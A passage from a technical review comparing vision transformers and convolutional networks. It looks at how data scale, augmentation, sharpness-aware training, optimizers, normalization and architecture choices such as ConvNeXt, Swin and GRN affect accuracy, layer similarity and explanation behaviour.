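Intermediate layers of ViT-L/16 and ViT-H/14 held more usable class information after pretraining on JFT-300M than after pretraining on ImageNet-1K. Linear probes on those layers, again trained on ten ImageNet images per class, were about 30 percentage points more accurate with JFT-300M pretraining. The networks pretrained on ImageNet had already trained on the tested classes, which should have helped them. But they had probably also trained on the images used to train the probes, and if they represented memorized images differently from new ones, the probes would have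 been less accurate on the test set.

These probes measure the quality of a representation, not its similarity to a CNN's. When both families were trained on JFT-300M, the larger ViTs had much stronger intermediate representations than the ResNets. So although more data makes a ViT's early attention more like convolution, it can also make its representations more useful than a ResNet's at the same relative depth.

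### CIFAR and SVHN

In *Understanding Why ViT Trains Badly on Small Datasets*, Zhu, Chen and Yang compared ViTs and convolutional networks on much smaller datasets. They trained a six-layer ViT with 9.6 million parameters and a ResNet-18 with 11.5 million, each for 500 passes through the data, with the same optimizer, learning rate, batch size and simple augmentation.

| Dataset | ViT accuracy (%) | ResNet-18 accuracy (%) |
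|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81.4 | 92.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 54.3 | 70.7 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 95.2 | 95.8 |

The CKA maps between the two networks split the same way. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, Zhu and colleagues did not find the correspondence between ViT and ResNet layers seen on JFT-300M. On SVHN, much of it remained. The lower layers of the two networks resembled each other, and the last ViT layers resembled nothing in the ResNet, but the ViT needed more layers than on JFT-300M to reach a comparable representation.

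They suggest that the ViT could learn locality on SVHN because recognizing digits is a simpler task. Dataset size could also be part of the explanation, since by their count SVHN has 600,000 images, compared with 50,000 in each CIFAR set. The CIFAR-10 attention maps do not fit well with a failure to learn locality, because they show the first layer attending to a small area and later layers attending more widely.

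The comparison with JFT-300M has other weaknesses. Zhu and colleagues made it by eye, using a published heatmap of much larger networks trained on larger images with a different recipe. They also compared different datasets without varying the size of any one. The results show that the layer correspondence found on JFT-300M is not universal, but they don't establish that data scale is the reason.

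### Augmentation as a substitute for data

Augmentation can change a ViT's attention as well as its accuracy. *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol* (2026) reports that ViTs can develop local heads on moderately sized datasets with the right augmentation and regularization. CutMix, which pastes a piece of one training image into another and mixes their labels accordingly, was the decisive factor in its experiments. The paper measures each head's mean attention distance and the entropy of its attention, which is low when the head concentrates on a few positions.

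*Locality Guidance for Improving Vision Transformers on Tiny Datasets* (2022) obtained a comparable effect on CIFAR-100 by adding a second training task that encourages locality. Mean attention distance fell, and one network's attention map became more like that of its pretrained counterpart. Both experiments measured attention directly, and they show that a ViT doesn't need hundreds of millions of images to learn local attention. Two networks with equally local heads could still extract different features, because where a ViT attends is only part of its representation.

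Steiner, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2021) ran the broadest study of augmentation as a substitute for data, *How to train your ViT?*, but measured only accuracy. They trained ViTs of several sizes on ImageNet-1K and ImageNet-22K (which they call ImageNet-21k). They tried 28 recipes for each, combining seven strengths of augmentation with two levels of regularization and two of weight decay. A well-chosen recipe on ImageNet-1K gave about the same accuracy as plain training on ImageNet-22K, which has roughly ten times as many images.

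This tenfold equivalence is between a good recipe on the smaller dataset and plain training on the larger one. With the best recipe for each dataset, larger networks still benefit from extra data. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet-1K after fine-tuning at 384-pixel resolution. Thirty passes through ImageNet-22K take about as much compute as 300 through ImageNet-1K, so the first two columns differ mainly in the number of distinct images.

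| Network | ImageNet-1K, 300 passes | ImageNet-22K, 30 passes | ImageNet-22K, 300 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S/16 | 80.7 | 80.2 | 83.7 |
| ViT-B/16 | 81.6 | 83.5 | 85.5 |
| ViT-L/16 | 77.2 | 84.5 | 85.6 |

At equal compute, training on more images makes almost no difference to the small network but adds about 7 points to the large one. Attention distances follow the same pattern, as ViT-L/16 developed local heads only when trained on JFT-300M, while ViT-B/32 developed them without it.

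Whether augmentation helps also depends on the amount of data and compute. On ImageNet-1K, nearly any form of it helped. On ImageNet-22K, it hurt all but the largest networks with 30 passes over the data, but helped more networks with 300.

Steiner and colleagues tested how well their networks transferred to 19 other tasks, but they did not compare layers or measure attention distances, and they trained no ordinary ResNets. With the same compute, a ViT pretrained on ImageNet-22K transferred significantly better than one pretrained on ImageNet-1K, although the difference on ImageNet itself was less clear. The ViT pretrained on ImageNet-22K had evidently learned more generally useful features. Augmentation can therefore make up for having less data on one benchmark without producing the same representation. Steiner and colleagues released more than 50,000 trained ViTs, so it should be possible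 to compare their layers directly.

### Sharpness-aware training

Some of a ViT's apparent need for data may be a problem of optimization. Chen, Hsieh and Gong (2021), in *When Vision Transformers Outperform ResNets without Pre-training or Strong Data Augmentations*, found that ViTs trained on ImageNet-1K end up in sharp minima, where a small change to the weights greatly increases the training loss. They used sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which looks for weights w whose whole neighbourhood has a low loss L:

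min over w of [max L(w + ε), over all ε with ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ]

Each update starts by estimating the worst direction within the radius ρ, which is the direction of the gradient:

ε = ρ · ∇L(w) / ‖∇L(w)‖

The optimizer then computes the gradient at w + ε and applies it to the original weights w. Each update takes two gradient computations, which roughly doubles the compute.

With basic augmentation, SAM raised the ImageNet accuracy of ResNet-152 by 0.8 points, ViT-B/16 by 5.3 and MLP-Mixer-B/16 by 11.0. A hybrid that feeds the output of a ResNet-50 into a base-sized ViT gained 2.7 points. Chen and colleagues conclude that the fewer assumptions about images are built into an architecture, the more it benefits from SAM.

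They also trained the networks on random subsets of ImageNet-1K, with and without stronger augmentation. The next table, calculated from their results, shows ResNet-152's lead over ViT-B/16 in percentage points. A negative number means the ViT was ahead.

| Share of ImageNet-1K | Basic training | SAM | Strong augmentation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3.9 | −0.6 | −0.8 | −2.6 |
| One half | 9.3 | 0.2 | 2.0 | −0.3 |
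| One quarter | 15.6 | 3.5 | 7.0 | 5.0 |
| One tenth | 21.8 | 11.0 | 20.7 | 13.8 |

Architecture, data and recipe clearly interact here. Under basic training, the ResNet's lead over the ViT grows more than fivefold when the dataset is cut to a tenth. SAM removes nearly all of the lead on half the data, but on a tenth the ResNet stays 11 points ahead even with SAM, and strong augmentation alone hardly narrows the gap. Chen and colleagues applied SAM to the original ViT training pipeline, so the rest of the recipe may differ between the two families within a column.

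The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, measures the loss's sharpest curvature. For ViT-B/16, it was 739 after basic training, 21 after SAM and 1,659 after strong augmentation. SAM and augmentation therefore led to very different solutions, although the ViT's accuracy was nearly the same with each (79.9% and 79.6%). SAM also reduced the number of active neurons in the ViT's first layer and made its attention maps look cleaner.

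Chen and colleagues computed neither CKA between layers nor attention distances, so these measurements don't show whether a ViT trained with SAM is more like a ResNet inside. They found that SAM helps less as the dataset grows, with a gain of only 1.4 points for ViT-B/16 pretrained on ImageNet-22K. This would be expected if SAM and additional data partly solve the same problem, but they may still lead to different features.

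### The optimizer and the course of training

Sharon and Dar trained a ResNet-18 and a ViT-B/16 on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, each with both Adam and SGD. They used CKA to compare each layer's representations at many pairs of moments in training. A block of high similarity in the resulting heatmap is a period in which the layer's representations change little.

Most runs lasted 4,000 passes through the data at a constant low learning rate, continuing long after the network classified nearly every training image correctly. Sharon and Dar distinguish an early phase of general learning, a phase of memorizing unusual or mislabelled images, and a final phase after the network fits the training data almost perfectly.

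These phases were distinct in the ViT, where most layers changed at the same time, while the ResNet's transitions were more gradual and differed between layers. The phases were also clearer with SGD than with Adam. Both the architecture and the optimizer therefore affect how representations develop during training, even on the same images.

Late in training, the first layer of a ResNet trained with Adam became more similar to a randomly initialized layer than to its own state at the best early stopping point. This did not happen in the ResNet trained with SGD or in the ViT, so the effect appeared only when convolution and Adam were combined. Adam rescales each weight's gradient according to how large that gradient has recently been. When Sharon and Dar effectively turned off this rescaling, the effect disappeared. It was also absent from narrower ResNets, so it depends on width as well.

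Sharon and Dar attribute the ViT's synchronized layers to its skip connections, citing the 2021 experiments, but they didn't remove any to check. Their ViT-B/16 is also many times larger than their ResNet-18, which could affect how abruptly it memorizes. The long training is another limitation, because a ViT that sees each JFT image only seven or fourteen times may never reach the final phase. The heatmaps compare each network with itself, so they can't show whether one optimizer makes a ViT more like a ResNet than the other does.

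### The missing CNN comparison

Raghu and colleagues compared JFT subsets only for ViTs. The same measurements for ResNets trained on 3%, 10% and all of the images would help to interpret their results. Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained suitable networks. They trained ViTs and ResNets on 9, 30 and 90 million JFT images and on the full dataset, with the same hyperparameters at every size. ResNets did better with less data but levelled off sooner. However, this experiment measured accuracy with linear classifiers trained on a few examples per class, not the similarity of layers.

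Other studies also lack the necessary comparison. Chen and colleagues included a ResNet in their experiments on ImageNet subsets, but measured accuracy rather than representations. Sharon and Dar trained one ResNet-18 on all of Tiny ImageNet (100,000 images) and another on half of it, but did not train a matching pair of ViTs. *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (2024) evaluated more than 600 models, varying both model size and the number of training images, but compared their representations with primate brains and behaviour. It found that scale helped most in matching higher visual areas, which is consistent with the idea that later stages of processing need more data.

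No published study seems to have measured layer similarity in CNNs and ViTs trained on the same series of subsets, so it is unknown whether the upper layers of a ViT need so much data because of attention or because the upper layers of any large network do. The accuracy figures are slight evidence that network size is the reason. Raghu and colleagues note that JFT-300M helps ResNet152x2 a great deal but adds little for the smaller ResNet50x1, and that large and small ViTs show a similar pattern.

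It is also unknown whether ViTs and CNNs become more similar or less similar overall as data increases. Answering that would require measuring CKA between the two families at each subset size, with several random seeds.

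## ConvNeXt, a convolutional network rebuilt on transformer lines

Liu and colleagues changed a ResNet step by step until it had nearly all of a transformer's design features except attention, so that they could separate the effects of those features. They used only ImageNet-1K and kept the training recipe fixed after the first step. They measured accuracy and did not compare layers, but their experiment is the most detailed account of which differences between the two families matter for performance.

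### From ResNet-50 to ConvNeXt-T

The changes are modeled on Swin-T ("tiny"), a Swin transformer that uses about 4.5 billion arithmetic operations per image. Like ResNet-50, it has four stages. Liu and colleagues kept the amount of computation roughly constant, since larger networks tend to be more accurate. Each accuracy from the second row to the ConvNeXt-T row is the mean of three training runs.

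| Network after each step | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Operations per image (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, original recipe | 76.1 | 4.1 |
| Transformer-style recipe | 78.8 | 4.1 |
| New stage ratio | 79.4 | 4.5 |
| Patchify stem | 79.5 | 4.4 |
| Depthwise convolution | 78.3 | 2.4 |
| More channels | 80.5 | 5.3 |
| Inverted bottleneck | 80.6 | 4.6 |
| Depthwise layer moved to start of block | 79.9 | 4.1 |
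| 7 × 7 filters | 80.6 | 4.2 |
| GELU activation | 80.6 | 4.2 |
| Fewer activations | 81.3 | 4.2 |
| Fewer normalization layers | 81.4 | 4.2 |
| LayerNorm | 81.5 | 4.5 |
| Separate downsampling (ConvNeXt-T) | 82.0 | 4.5 |
| Swin-T, for comparison | 81.3 | 4.5 |

After changing the recipe, Liu and colleagues changed the number of blocks in the four stages from 3, 4, 6 and 3 to 3, 3, 9 and 3, to match Swin-T's proportions. This raised accuracy by about half a point. They then replaced ResNet-50's stem, the layers that first process the image, with a "patchify" stem that cuts the image into separate 4 × 4 patches. This added 0.15 points, less than the standard deviation between runs (0.18).

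The next step was a switch to depthwise convolution, which mixes information only across positions. Separate 1 × 1 convolutions mix the channels, as the MLP does in a transformer. The switch nearly halved the computation but lowered accuracy by 1.2 points. Widening the first stage from 64 to 96 channels, as in Swin-T, then raised accuracy by 2.2 points. Together, the two steps raised accuracy by 1.0 point, but the wider network also needs 19% more operations than the one with the patchify stem, so its size may account for part of the gain.

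A ResNet-50 block narrows its channels before the spatial convolution and widens them afterwards. An inverted bottleneck does the reverse, making the middle four times as wide as the ends, like a transformer's MLP. This change raised accuracy by only 0.1 points in the ResNet-50 version, but by 0.8 when Liu and colleagues repeated the steps with the larger ResNet-200.

To give the network a wider view of the image, closer to that of attention, ConvNeXt's designers moved the depthwise layer to the start of the block, where there are fewer channels, and enlarged its filters from 3 × 3 to 7 × 7. The move lowered accuracy by 0.7 points, but the larger filters brought it back to about where it started. Together, the two changes reduced computation by about a tenth. Filters of 9 × 9 and 11 × 11 did not improve accuracy further, and in the larger network accuracy stopped improving at 5 × 5.

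The remaining steps changed smaller details. Replacing the ReLU activation function with GELU, a smoother function common in transformers, did not change accuracy. Keeping only one activation per block added 0.7 points, as much as the larger filters did. Removing two normalization layers from each block and replacing batch normalization with LayerNorm each added about 0.1 points, no more than the usual variation between runs. Finally, Liu and colleagues used separate 2 × 2 convolutions to lower the resolution between stages. Training diverged until they added normalization layers wherever the resolution changed, after which accuracy rose by half a point.

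The finished network shows that a CNN can match Swin-T without attention. It is less clear that convolution is better, because Swin-T's 81.3% comes from an earlier paper with a similar but not identical recipe, and ConvNeXt's lead falls to 0.1 and 0.3 points at the next two sizes. Pretraining on the larger ImageNet-22K doesn't put Swin ahead either. ConvNeXt then leads by 0.6 points at the "base" size and 0.3 at "large". But Swin has locality built in, so we can learn little from this comparison about how a plain ViT benefits from data.

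### How much of the gap comes from the recipe

Swin-T leads the original ResNet-50 by 81.3 − 76.1 = 5.2 points. The new training recipe alone closes 2.7 of those points, or 52%. For ResNet-200 and Swin-B, it closes 2.9 of 5.3 points, or 55%. The recipe therefore removes about half of these transformers' apparent advantage without any change to the CNN's architecture.

This split depends on changing the recipe first. Liu and colleagues trained ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-T with the new recipe and took the original ResNet-50's 76.1% from PyTorch's published models, which leaves one of the four combinations of architecture and recipe unknown:

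| | Original recipe | Transformer-style recipe |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1 | 78.8 |
| ConvNeXt-T | x | 82.0 |

The total improvement is 5.9 points. If the recipe is changed first, it accounts for 2.7 points and the architecture for 3.2. If the architecture is changed first, it accounts for x − 76.1 points and the recipe for 82.0 − x, where x is ConvNeXt-T's percentage accuracy with the original recipe. The two orders give the same split only if x is 79.3. If x were 77.0, the architecture would account for 0.9 points and the recipe for 5.0. Dividing up Swin-T's 5.2-point lead has the same problem, because it would require training Swin-T with the original recipe.

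The value of x is unlikely to be exactly 79.3, because Liu and colleagues chose their design by testing it under the new recipe. They also note two cases in which the effect of one choice depends on another. They averaged the weights over the course of training for the final ConvNeXt models but not in these experiments, because averaging severely harms networks with batch normalization. Replacing batch normalization with LayerNorm worsens an original ResNet, but the modernized network trains well with LayerNorm.

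The new recipe also came from transformers, so it may not have been the best one for a ResNet. In *ResNet strikes back*, Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (2021) searched for a better recipe for an unmodified ResNet-50. ResNet-50 had reached 78.4% accuracy with the recipe of DeiT, a ViT trained on ImageNet-1K alone. With their 300-epoch recipe, A2, it averaged 79.7% over 100 random seeds. A2 differs from DeiT's recipe in several ways, including much weaker image blending, a different optimizer (LAMB), and a loss that treats both classes in a blended image as fully present instead of assigning each a share.

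A2 closes 3.6 of the 5.2 points between the original ResNet-50 and Swin-T, or 69%. A longer version, A1, trains for 600 epochs and reaches 80.4%, which closes 83% of the gap. Swin-T might also improve with similar effort, so these percentages aren't final. But they show that the 2.7-point gain in the ConvNeXt experiment came from one particular recipe, and that a ResNet can gain considerably more from others.

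Wightman and colleagues also tuned one training recipe for ResNet-50 and another for DeiT-S, a ViT with about the same number of parameters, then trained each network with both recipes. The two recipes used the same number of epochs and batch size.

| | A2, tuned for ResNet-50 | T2, tuned for DeiT-S |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.9 | 79.2 |
| DeiT-S | 79.6 | 80.4 |

DeiT-S leads by 1.2 points with its own recipe but trails by 0.3 with the other network's, an interaction of 1.5 points. The average differences are smaller. DeiT-S leads by 0.45 points averaged over the two recipes, and the recipes differ by only 0.05 averaged over the two networks. A comparison using just one of the recipes would be perfectly matched, but which network came out ahead would depend on the recipe chosen.

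The choice of test images also matters. On ImageNet-V2, a separate test set, DeiT-S was ahead with both recipes, but its lead with A2 was only 0.2 points, about the standard deviation that Wightman and colleagues measured between ResNet-50 runs on that set.

### ConvNeXt with one resolution

ConvNeXt and Swin are both hierarchical, while an ordinary ViT is isotropic. Liu and colleagues therefore also built isotropic ConvNeXts, which keep a 14 × 14 grid throughout and have the same feature widths as ViTs. The small ConvNeXt reached 79.7%, compared with 79.8% for ViT-S. ConvNeXt-B reached 82.0% and ViT-B 81.8%, and both large models reached 82.6%. The ViT results come from other papers that used improved training recipes, so differences of 0.1 or 0.2 points mean very little.

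Together with those of the hierarchical networks, these results allow a rough comparison of each token mixer with and without hierarchy. The networks within each size need similar amounts of computation.

| Token mixer | Smaller, isotropic | Smaller, hierarchical | Base, isotropic | Base, hierarchical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution | 79.7 | 82.1 | 82.0 | 83.8 |
| Attention | 79.8 | 81.3 | 81.8 | 83.5 |

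Hierarchy adds 1.5 to 2.4 points of accuracy, while switching between convolution and attention changes it by at most 0.8. The comparison is imperfect because Swin both lowers the resolution and confines attention to local windows, and the transformers' training recipes differ. Still, hierarchy seems to matter more than the token mixer for accuracy on ImageNet-1K.

### ConvMixer and the case for patches

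Trockman and Kolter (2022) suggested in *Convolutions Attention MLPs Patches Are All You Need?* that ViTs may owe part of their success to patches. Their network, ConvMixer, cuts the image into patches and then alternates depthwise convolutions with 1 × 1 convolutions at a constant resolution. A version with 52 million parameters reached 81.4% on ImageNet. ResNet-152, with 60 million, reached 79.6% with the same training settings, and DeiT-B, with 86 million, reached 81.8% with a longer and better-tuned recipe.

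ConvMixer is good evidence that a patch-based network can do well without attention, but weaker evidence that patches are the reason, because it also differs from ResNet-152 in its constant resolution, depthwise convolutions and large filters. Shrinking the filters from 9 × 9 to 3 × 3 alone lowers accuracy by about a point. Enlarging the patches from 7 to 14 pixels, close to the 16 of a standard ViT, lowers accuracy to 78.9%. Trockman and Kolter call for more experiments to separate the effect of patches from that of the other design choices.

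The ConvNeXt experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of patches, and switching to a patchify stem made almost no difference there. The claim about ConvMixer could still hold, because ConvMixer's patches do all the downsampling at once, while ConvNeXt lowers the resolution again between stages. But ConvMixer's lead over ResNet-152 also depends on the training recipe. It shrinks from 1.7 points to 0.2 when ConvMixer trained with settings adapted from A1 (82.2%) is compared with the ResNet-152 that Wightman and colleagues trained with A1 itself (82.0%).

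### Why equal accuracy is not enough

Accuracy measures how many images a network gets right, not which ones or how. The isotropic ConvNeXt-B gets 18.0% of the test images wrong and ViT-B 18.2%, so the share of images that only one of them gets right could be anywhere from 0.2%, if their errors overlap as much as possible, to 36.2%, if they never overlap. Even complete agreement would only show that their final answers match, and Davari and colleagues showed that training can reshape a network's CKA heatmap while keeping its outputs almost the same.

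Networks with similar accuracy can also respond differently to corrupted images. ConvNeXt-B's accuracy is only 0.4 points higher than Swin-B's on ordinary ImageNet images. On ImageNet-C, which adds corruptions such as noise and blur, its error score is 46.8 against Swin-B's 54.4. The two networks have similar designs, but they evidently don't rely on exactly the same features. Small differences in training recipe could also contribute to the gap.

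### Direct comparisons of layers

Mahaut and Baroni (2026), in *Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations*, compared the layers of ConvNeXt and ViT directly. Instead of CKA they used information imbalance, which tests whether images that are neighbours in one layer are also neighbours in another. For N images and two layers A and B, it is

Δ(A → B) = (2/N) × (mean rank in B of each image's nearest neighbour in A)

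A value near 0 means B keeps A's nearest neighbours, and a value near 1 means their ranks in B are random. With the 10,000 images used here, 0.2 means an image's nearest neighbour in A is on average about its 1,000th nearest in B. Unlike CKA, the measure can have different values from A to B and from B to A.

The main comparison included a ConvNeXt with 350 million parameters and a ViT with 304 million, both trained to classify images. The neighbourhoods changed smoothly with depth in the ViT, which fits the uniform CKA heatmaps of Raghu and colleagues, but erratically in ConvNeXt. The imbalance relative to one of ConvNeXt's middle layers was about 0.2 at layer 5, 0.3 at layer 6 and below 0.2 at the next layer. The changes between adjacent layers had a standard deviation of at least 0.1 in ConvNeXt and less than 0.05 in the other models.

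Linear probes for single classes gave a similar result. In ConvNeXt, a class could be easy to read from one layer, hard to read from the next and easy again later. Mahaut and Baroni interpret this as specialization, with different layers suited to different classes. The extreme cases need some caution because the probes used ImageNet's validation set, which averages 50 images per class, and testing on a tenth of it leaves about five per class. But small samples can't be the whole explanation, because the ViT's results varied more smoothly across layers with equally few examples.

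Still, layers at similar relative depths in the two networks generally resembled each other most. Both networks also grouped images less by color, edges and texture in their late layers, while DINOv2, a ViT trained without labels, kept this low-level information to the end. In this respect, the supervised ViT is more like the supervised ConvNeXt than like DINOv2, so the training objective seems to matter more than the architecture.

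Training also affects how smooth ConvNeXt is. Two versions trained without labels were markedly smoother than the supervised ones, though still less smooth than the ViTs. One of them, ConvNeXt V2, also has an extra normalization layer, and the other, trained with the DINOv3 method, also used different training data. These results suggest that training accounts for part of the difference in smoothness between ConvNeXt and the ViTs, and architecture for the rest, but they don't show how much each contributes.

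Mahaut and Baroni suspect that convolution's local filters cause the irregularity. Hierarchy could also be the cause, since ConvNeXt has stages and none of the transformers in the study do. Adding Swin and an isotropic ConvNeXt would separate the two explanations. The literature also seems to lack a CKA comparison of ConvNeXt with ResNet and Swin. Including the intermediate networks between ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-T would show at which step the heatmap begins to change.

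### Masked training and ConvNeXt V2

Woo, Debnath and colleagues (2023) found in *ConvNeXt V2* that ConvNeXt's features can depend strongly on both architecture and training objective. They trained it as a masked autoencoder, which reconstructs the hidden parts of an image. This objective had worked very well for ViTs. They hid 60% of each image and used sparse convolutions, which compute only at the visible positions. After 800 epochs of this pretraining and 100 of fine-tuning with labels, ConvNeXt-B reached 83.7% accuracy, slightly below the 83.8% it reaches with 300 epochs of ordinary supervised training.

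When Woo and colleagues inspected the pretrained network, they found that many channels in the wide middle part of its blocks were dead or saturated, and that many others were redundant. To measure this collapse, they computed the average cosine distance between channels:

distance = (1/C²) Σ (1 − cos(Xᵢ, Xⱼ))/2, summed over all pairs of channels i and j

Here Xᵢ lists the activations of channel i at every position, and C is the number of channels. Two channels with the same pattern have a distance of 0, and two orthogonal ones have a distance of 0.5. On 1,000 images, the masked ConvNeXt collapsed severely. A supervised ConvNeXt lost diversity only in its last layers, and a ViT trained as a masked autoencoder did not collapse. So neither the architecture nor the objective alone was enough to cause the collapse.

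The remedy was a new layer, global response normalization (GRN). It measures the strength of each channel by its length ‖Xᵢ‖, divides that by the average length over all channels, and rescales the channel accordingly:

new Xᵢ = Xᵢ + γ · Xᵢ · ‖Xᵢ‖/(mean length) + β

The numbers γ and β are learned and start at zero, so at first the layer changes nothing. Suppose two channels have lengths 3 and 1, with γ = 1 and β = 0. Their mean length is 2, so the first channel grows to 3 + 3 × 1.5 = 7.5 and the second to 1 + 1 × 0.5 = 1.5. The ratio of their lengths rises from 3 to 5. This competition between channels makes them less likely to all respond alike.

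With GRN, the channels stayed diverse at every depth, much as in the masked ViT. Woo and colleagues also crossed the new design with the objective:

| | Supervised | Masked pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | 83.8 | 83.7 |
| ConvNeXt V2-B | 84.3 | 84.6 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 84.3 | 84.4 |
| ConvNeXt V2-L | 84.5 | 85.6 |

The new design adds 0.5 points to the base network's accuracy with supervised training and 0.9 with masked pretraining, an interaction of 0.4. In the large network, it adds 0.2 and 1.2, an interaction of 1.0. If accuracy varies between runs by about 0.1 points, as it does for ResNet-50, the interaction is far too big to be chance in the large network but less certain in the base network.

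Layers other than GRN also help. Two older methods of reweighting features reached 84.4% and 84.5% in ConvNeXt-B, with about 20 million more parameters, whereas an added LayerNorm reached only 83.8%. Later work still relies on GRN. *BenthicDINO* (2026), for example, uses ConvNeXt V2 for sonar images to avoid collapse under a masked objective, but it repeats the earlier explanation without testing it independently.

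Here a clear difference between a CNN and a ViT disappeared even though the CNN kept its convolutions. Someone who compared only the original ConvNeXt with the ViT under masked training could easily have blamed convolution for the redundant channels. However, channel diversity is a narrow measure, and two networks with equally diverse channels may still represent different things.

Masked training can also change how layers relate to one another. *Revealing the Dark Secrets of Masked Image Modeling* (2022) used CKA to compare the layers of SwinV2-B, a later Swin transformer, after supervised and masked training. The layers differed from one another after supervised training but were almost the same throughout the network after masked training. Hierarchy may therefore produce stages in a CKA heatmap only under some training objectives, including the supervised one Park and Kim used when they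 found stages in Swin.

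## Changing normalization and kernel size in ConvNeXt and Swin

Liu and colleagues measured how each step from ResNet-50 to ConvNeXt affects accuracy. In *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022) instead hid parts of images and recorded how far each network's confidence fell. They then retrained ConvNeXt and Swin with smaller filters or windows and with different normalization layers. Changing the normalization had a larger effect than reducing the filter or window size, and this effect was about as strong in ConvNeXt as in Swin.

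### Explanations and sub-explanations

A minimal sufficient explanation, a concept from *One Explanation is Not Enough* (2020), is a smallest set of image patches that leaves a network almost as confident as the full image does. Jiang and colleagues divided each image into a 7 × 7 grid and blurred everything outside a chosen set of patches. Let f(N) be the network's confidence in its original prediction when only the patches in N are sharp, and f(I) its confidence for the full image. N is an explanation if

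f(N) ≥ 0.9 · f(I), and f(M) < 0.9 · f(I) for every smaller set M within N

A grid of 49 patches has about 563 trillion subsets, far too many to test. A beam search instead builds combinations step by step, keeping only the most promising at each step (here, five). It often finds several explanations for one image but can miss others. The number it finds also depends on how much the explanations may overlap. For VGG, an older CNN, *One Explanation is Not Enough* reports an average of 1.7 explanations per image when they cannot share any patches and 4.2 when they can share one.

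Jiang and colleagues then deleted patches from each explanation one at a time, stopping when confidence fell below half its value on the full image. They call the smaller sets sub-explanations. A network has many sub-explanations if its confidence declines gradually as patches are deleted.

### Compositional and disjunctive behaviour

Suppose two networks both recognize a bird with a confidence of 0.90. The numbers below are invented.

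| Visible patches | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Head, wing and tail | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Head and wing | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Head and tail | 0.66 | 0.22 |
| Wing and tail | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Tail and feet | 0.40 | 0.83 |
| Head alone | 0.50 | 0.20 |

An explanation needs a confidence of at least 0.81. Network A has one explanation, which consists of the head, wing and tail. Four of its subsets keep at least half of the full confidence: the three pairs and the head alone. Jiang and colleagues call this behaviour compositional because several parts contribute jointly to the decision, and losing one only weakens it.

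Network B has two explanations, head with wing and tail with feet, but no sub-explanations, because its confidence collapses when either patch is removed from a pair. This behaviour is disjunctive, meaning that any of several small combinations of patches is enough. Both networks still work when the head is hidden. A's confidence falls to about 0.60, while B's stays at 0.83 because the tail and feet are sufficient.

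### The pattern in trained networks

The next table gives per-image averages over 5,000 ImageNet validation images. The last two columns give the number of sub-explanations that keep at least 80% and at least 50% of full-image confidence.

| Network | Explanations | Patches in each | Sub-explanations, 80% | Sub-explanations, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, older recipe | 6.8 | 7.3 | 54 | 297 |
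| ResNet50-D, modern augmentation | 9.9 | 6.0 | 147 | 332 |
| ResNet50-C2, modern augmentation | 11.0 | 5.9 | 89 | 569 |
| ResNet50-C1, modern augmentation | 9.5 | 6.4 | 194 | 592 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 10.3 | 6.1 | 980 | 5,360 |
| Swin-T | 8.9 | 8.0 | 222 | 7,268 |
| DeiT-S | 9.0 | 7.7 | 72 | 2,408 |
| DeiT-S, distilled | 10.2 | 5.8 | 58 | 468 |

At the 50% threshold, DeiT-S has at least four times as many sub-explanations as any of the ResNets, although it is no more accurate than the three modern ones. ConvNeXt-T's explanations are small and numerous, like those of a modern ResNet, but it has thousands of sub-explanations, as Swin does.

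Modern augmentation gave the ResNets more and smaller explanations, but at the 50% threshold it at most doubled the number of sub-explanations. The recipe therefore seems to account for little of the gap between ResNet50 and ConvNeXt-T at that threshold. Its effect is larger at the 80% threshold, where ResNet50-C1 has 3.6 times as many sub-explanations as ResNet50, but ConvNeXt-T still has five times as many as ResNet50-C1. The modern ResNets' extra explanations may accompany higher accuracy, since Kawano, Kutsuna and Sano (2024), in *How many views does your deep neural network use for prediction?*, found a clear relationship between accuracy and the number of distinct sufficient views across CNNs and transformers.

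The contrast between families is less general than it appears in the last column. At the 80% threshold, DeiT-S has fewer sub-explanations than any of the three modern ResNets. Its confidence falls below 80% about as easily as theirs, but stays above 50% for many more combinations.

The averages probably also depend heavily on a minority of images. A six-patch explanation has only 62 smaller non-empty subsets, while a twelve-patch one has 4,094. Ten explanations of six patches, roughly ConvNeXt-T's average, would give at most 620 sub-explanations if each subset counted once. For the average to reach 5,360, either some images must have much larger explanations, or the same subset must be counted again each time a different order of deletions leads to it. Medians would better describe a typical image.

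### Distillation from a CNN

Distillation trains a student network to match the predictions of a teacher network, usually alongside the true labels. The distilled DeiT-S, whose teacher was a CNN, has 81% fewer sub-explanations at the 50% threshold than the ordinary DeiT-S, and its explanations are smaller. The distilled version of PiT-S, the hierarchical transformer, has 334 sub-explanations, compared with 3,862 for the ordinary version. On one photograph, the distilled DeiT-S has 50 explanations, while the other networks have between 3 and 19.

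Both versions of DeiT-S use self-attention and layer normalization. A transformer can therefore acquire a CNN's disjunctive behaviour from its training signal alone, so neither attention nor layer normalization guarantees compositional behaviour.

### The retrained networks

To find out why ConvNeXt and Swin have so many sub-explanations, Jiang and colleagues first reduced how far the models mix information by shrinking ConvNeXt's filters from 7 × 7 to 3 × 3 and Swin's attention windows in the first two stages from 7 × 7 to 4 × 4 tokens. They then replaced the layer normalization in these modified models. The sub-explanations in the table keep at least 50% of full-image confidence, and the figures come from the conference version, *Comparing the Decision Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation* (2024).

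| Network | Accuracy (%) | Explanations | Patches in each | Sub-explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 82.1 | 10.3 | 6.1 | 5,360 |
| 3 × 3 filters | 81.3 | 9.3 | 6.6 | 3,090 |
| 3 × 3 filters, batch normalization | 80.8 | 9.3 | 6.5 | 673 |
| 3 × 3 filters, group normalization | 82.0 | 6.6 | 8.0 | 7,477 |
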